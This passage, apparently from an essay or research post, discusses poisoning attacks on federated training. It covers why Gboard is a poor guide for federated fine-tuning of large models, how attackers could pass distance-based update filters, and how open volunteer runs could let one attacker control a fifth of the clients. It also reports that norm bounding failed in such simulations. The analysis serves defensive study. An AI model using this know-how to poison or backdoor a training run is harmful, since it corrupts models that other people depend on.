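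Gboard is therefore a poor guide to how attacks would affect federated fine-tuning, in which clients adapt a large existing model to their own data. A larger model makes it easier for attackers to pass filters that measure total distance if clients send updates directly, but attackers lose most of that advantage if clients upload data to secure hardware instead.

Training runs that anyone can join over the internet could be much more exposed. The argument that phone systems are safe relies on attestation and the price of real phones, while hospitals and banks are bound by contracts. A volunteer project without such barriers would have to make joining harder in another way, for example by requiring participants to do work that the organisers can verify. Otherwise, an attacker with a few rented computers might be able to run a fifth of the participants. Simulations with 20% malicious clients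 are unrealistic for Gboard but would then be a reasonable test, and norm bounding failed on CIFAR-10 in those simulations.
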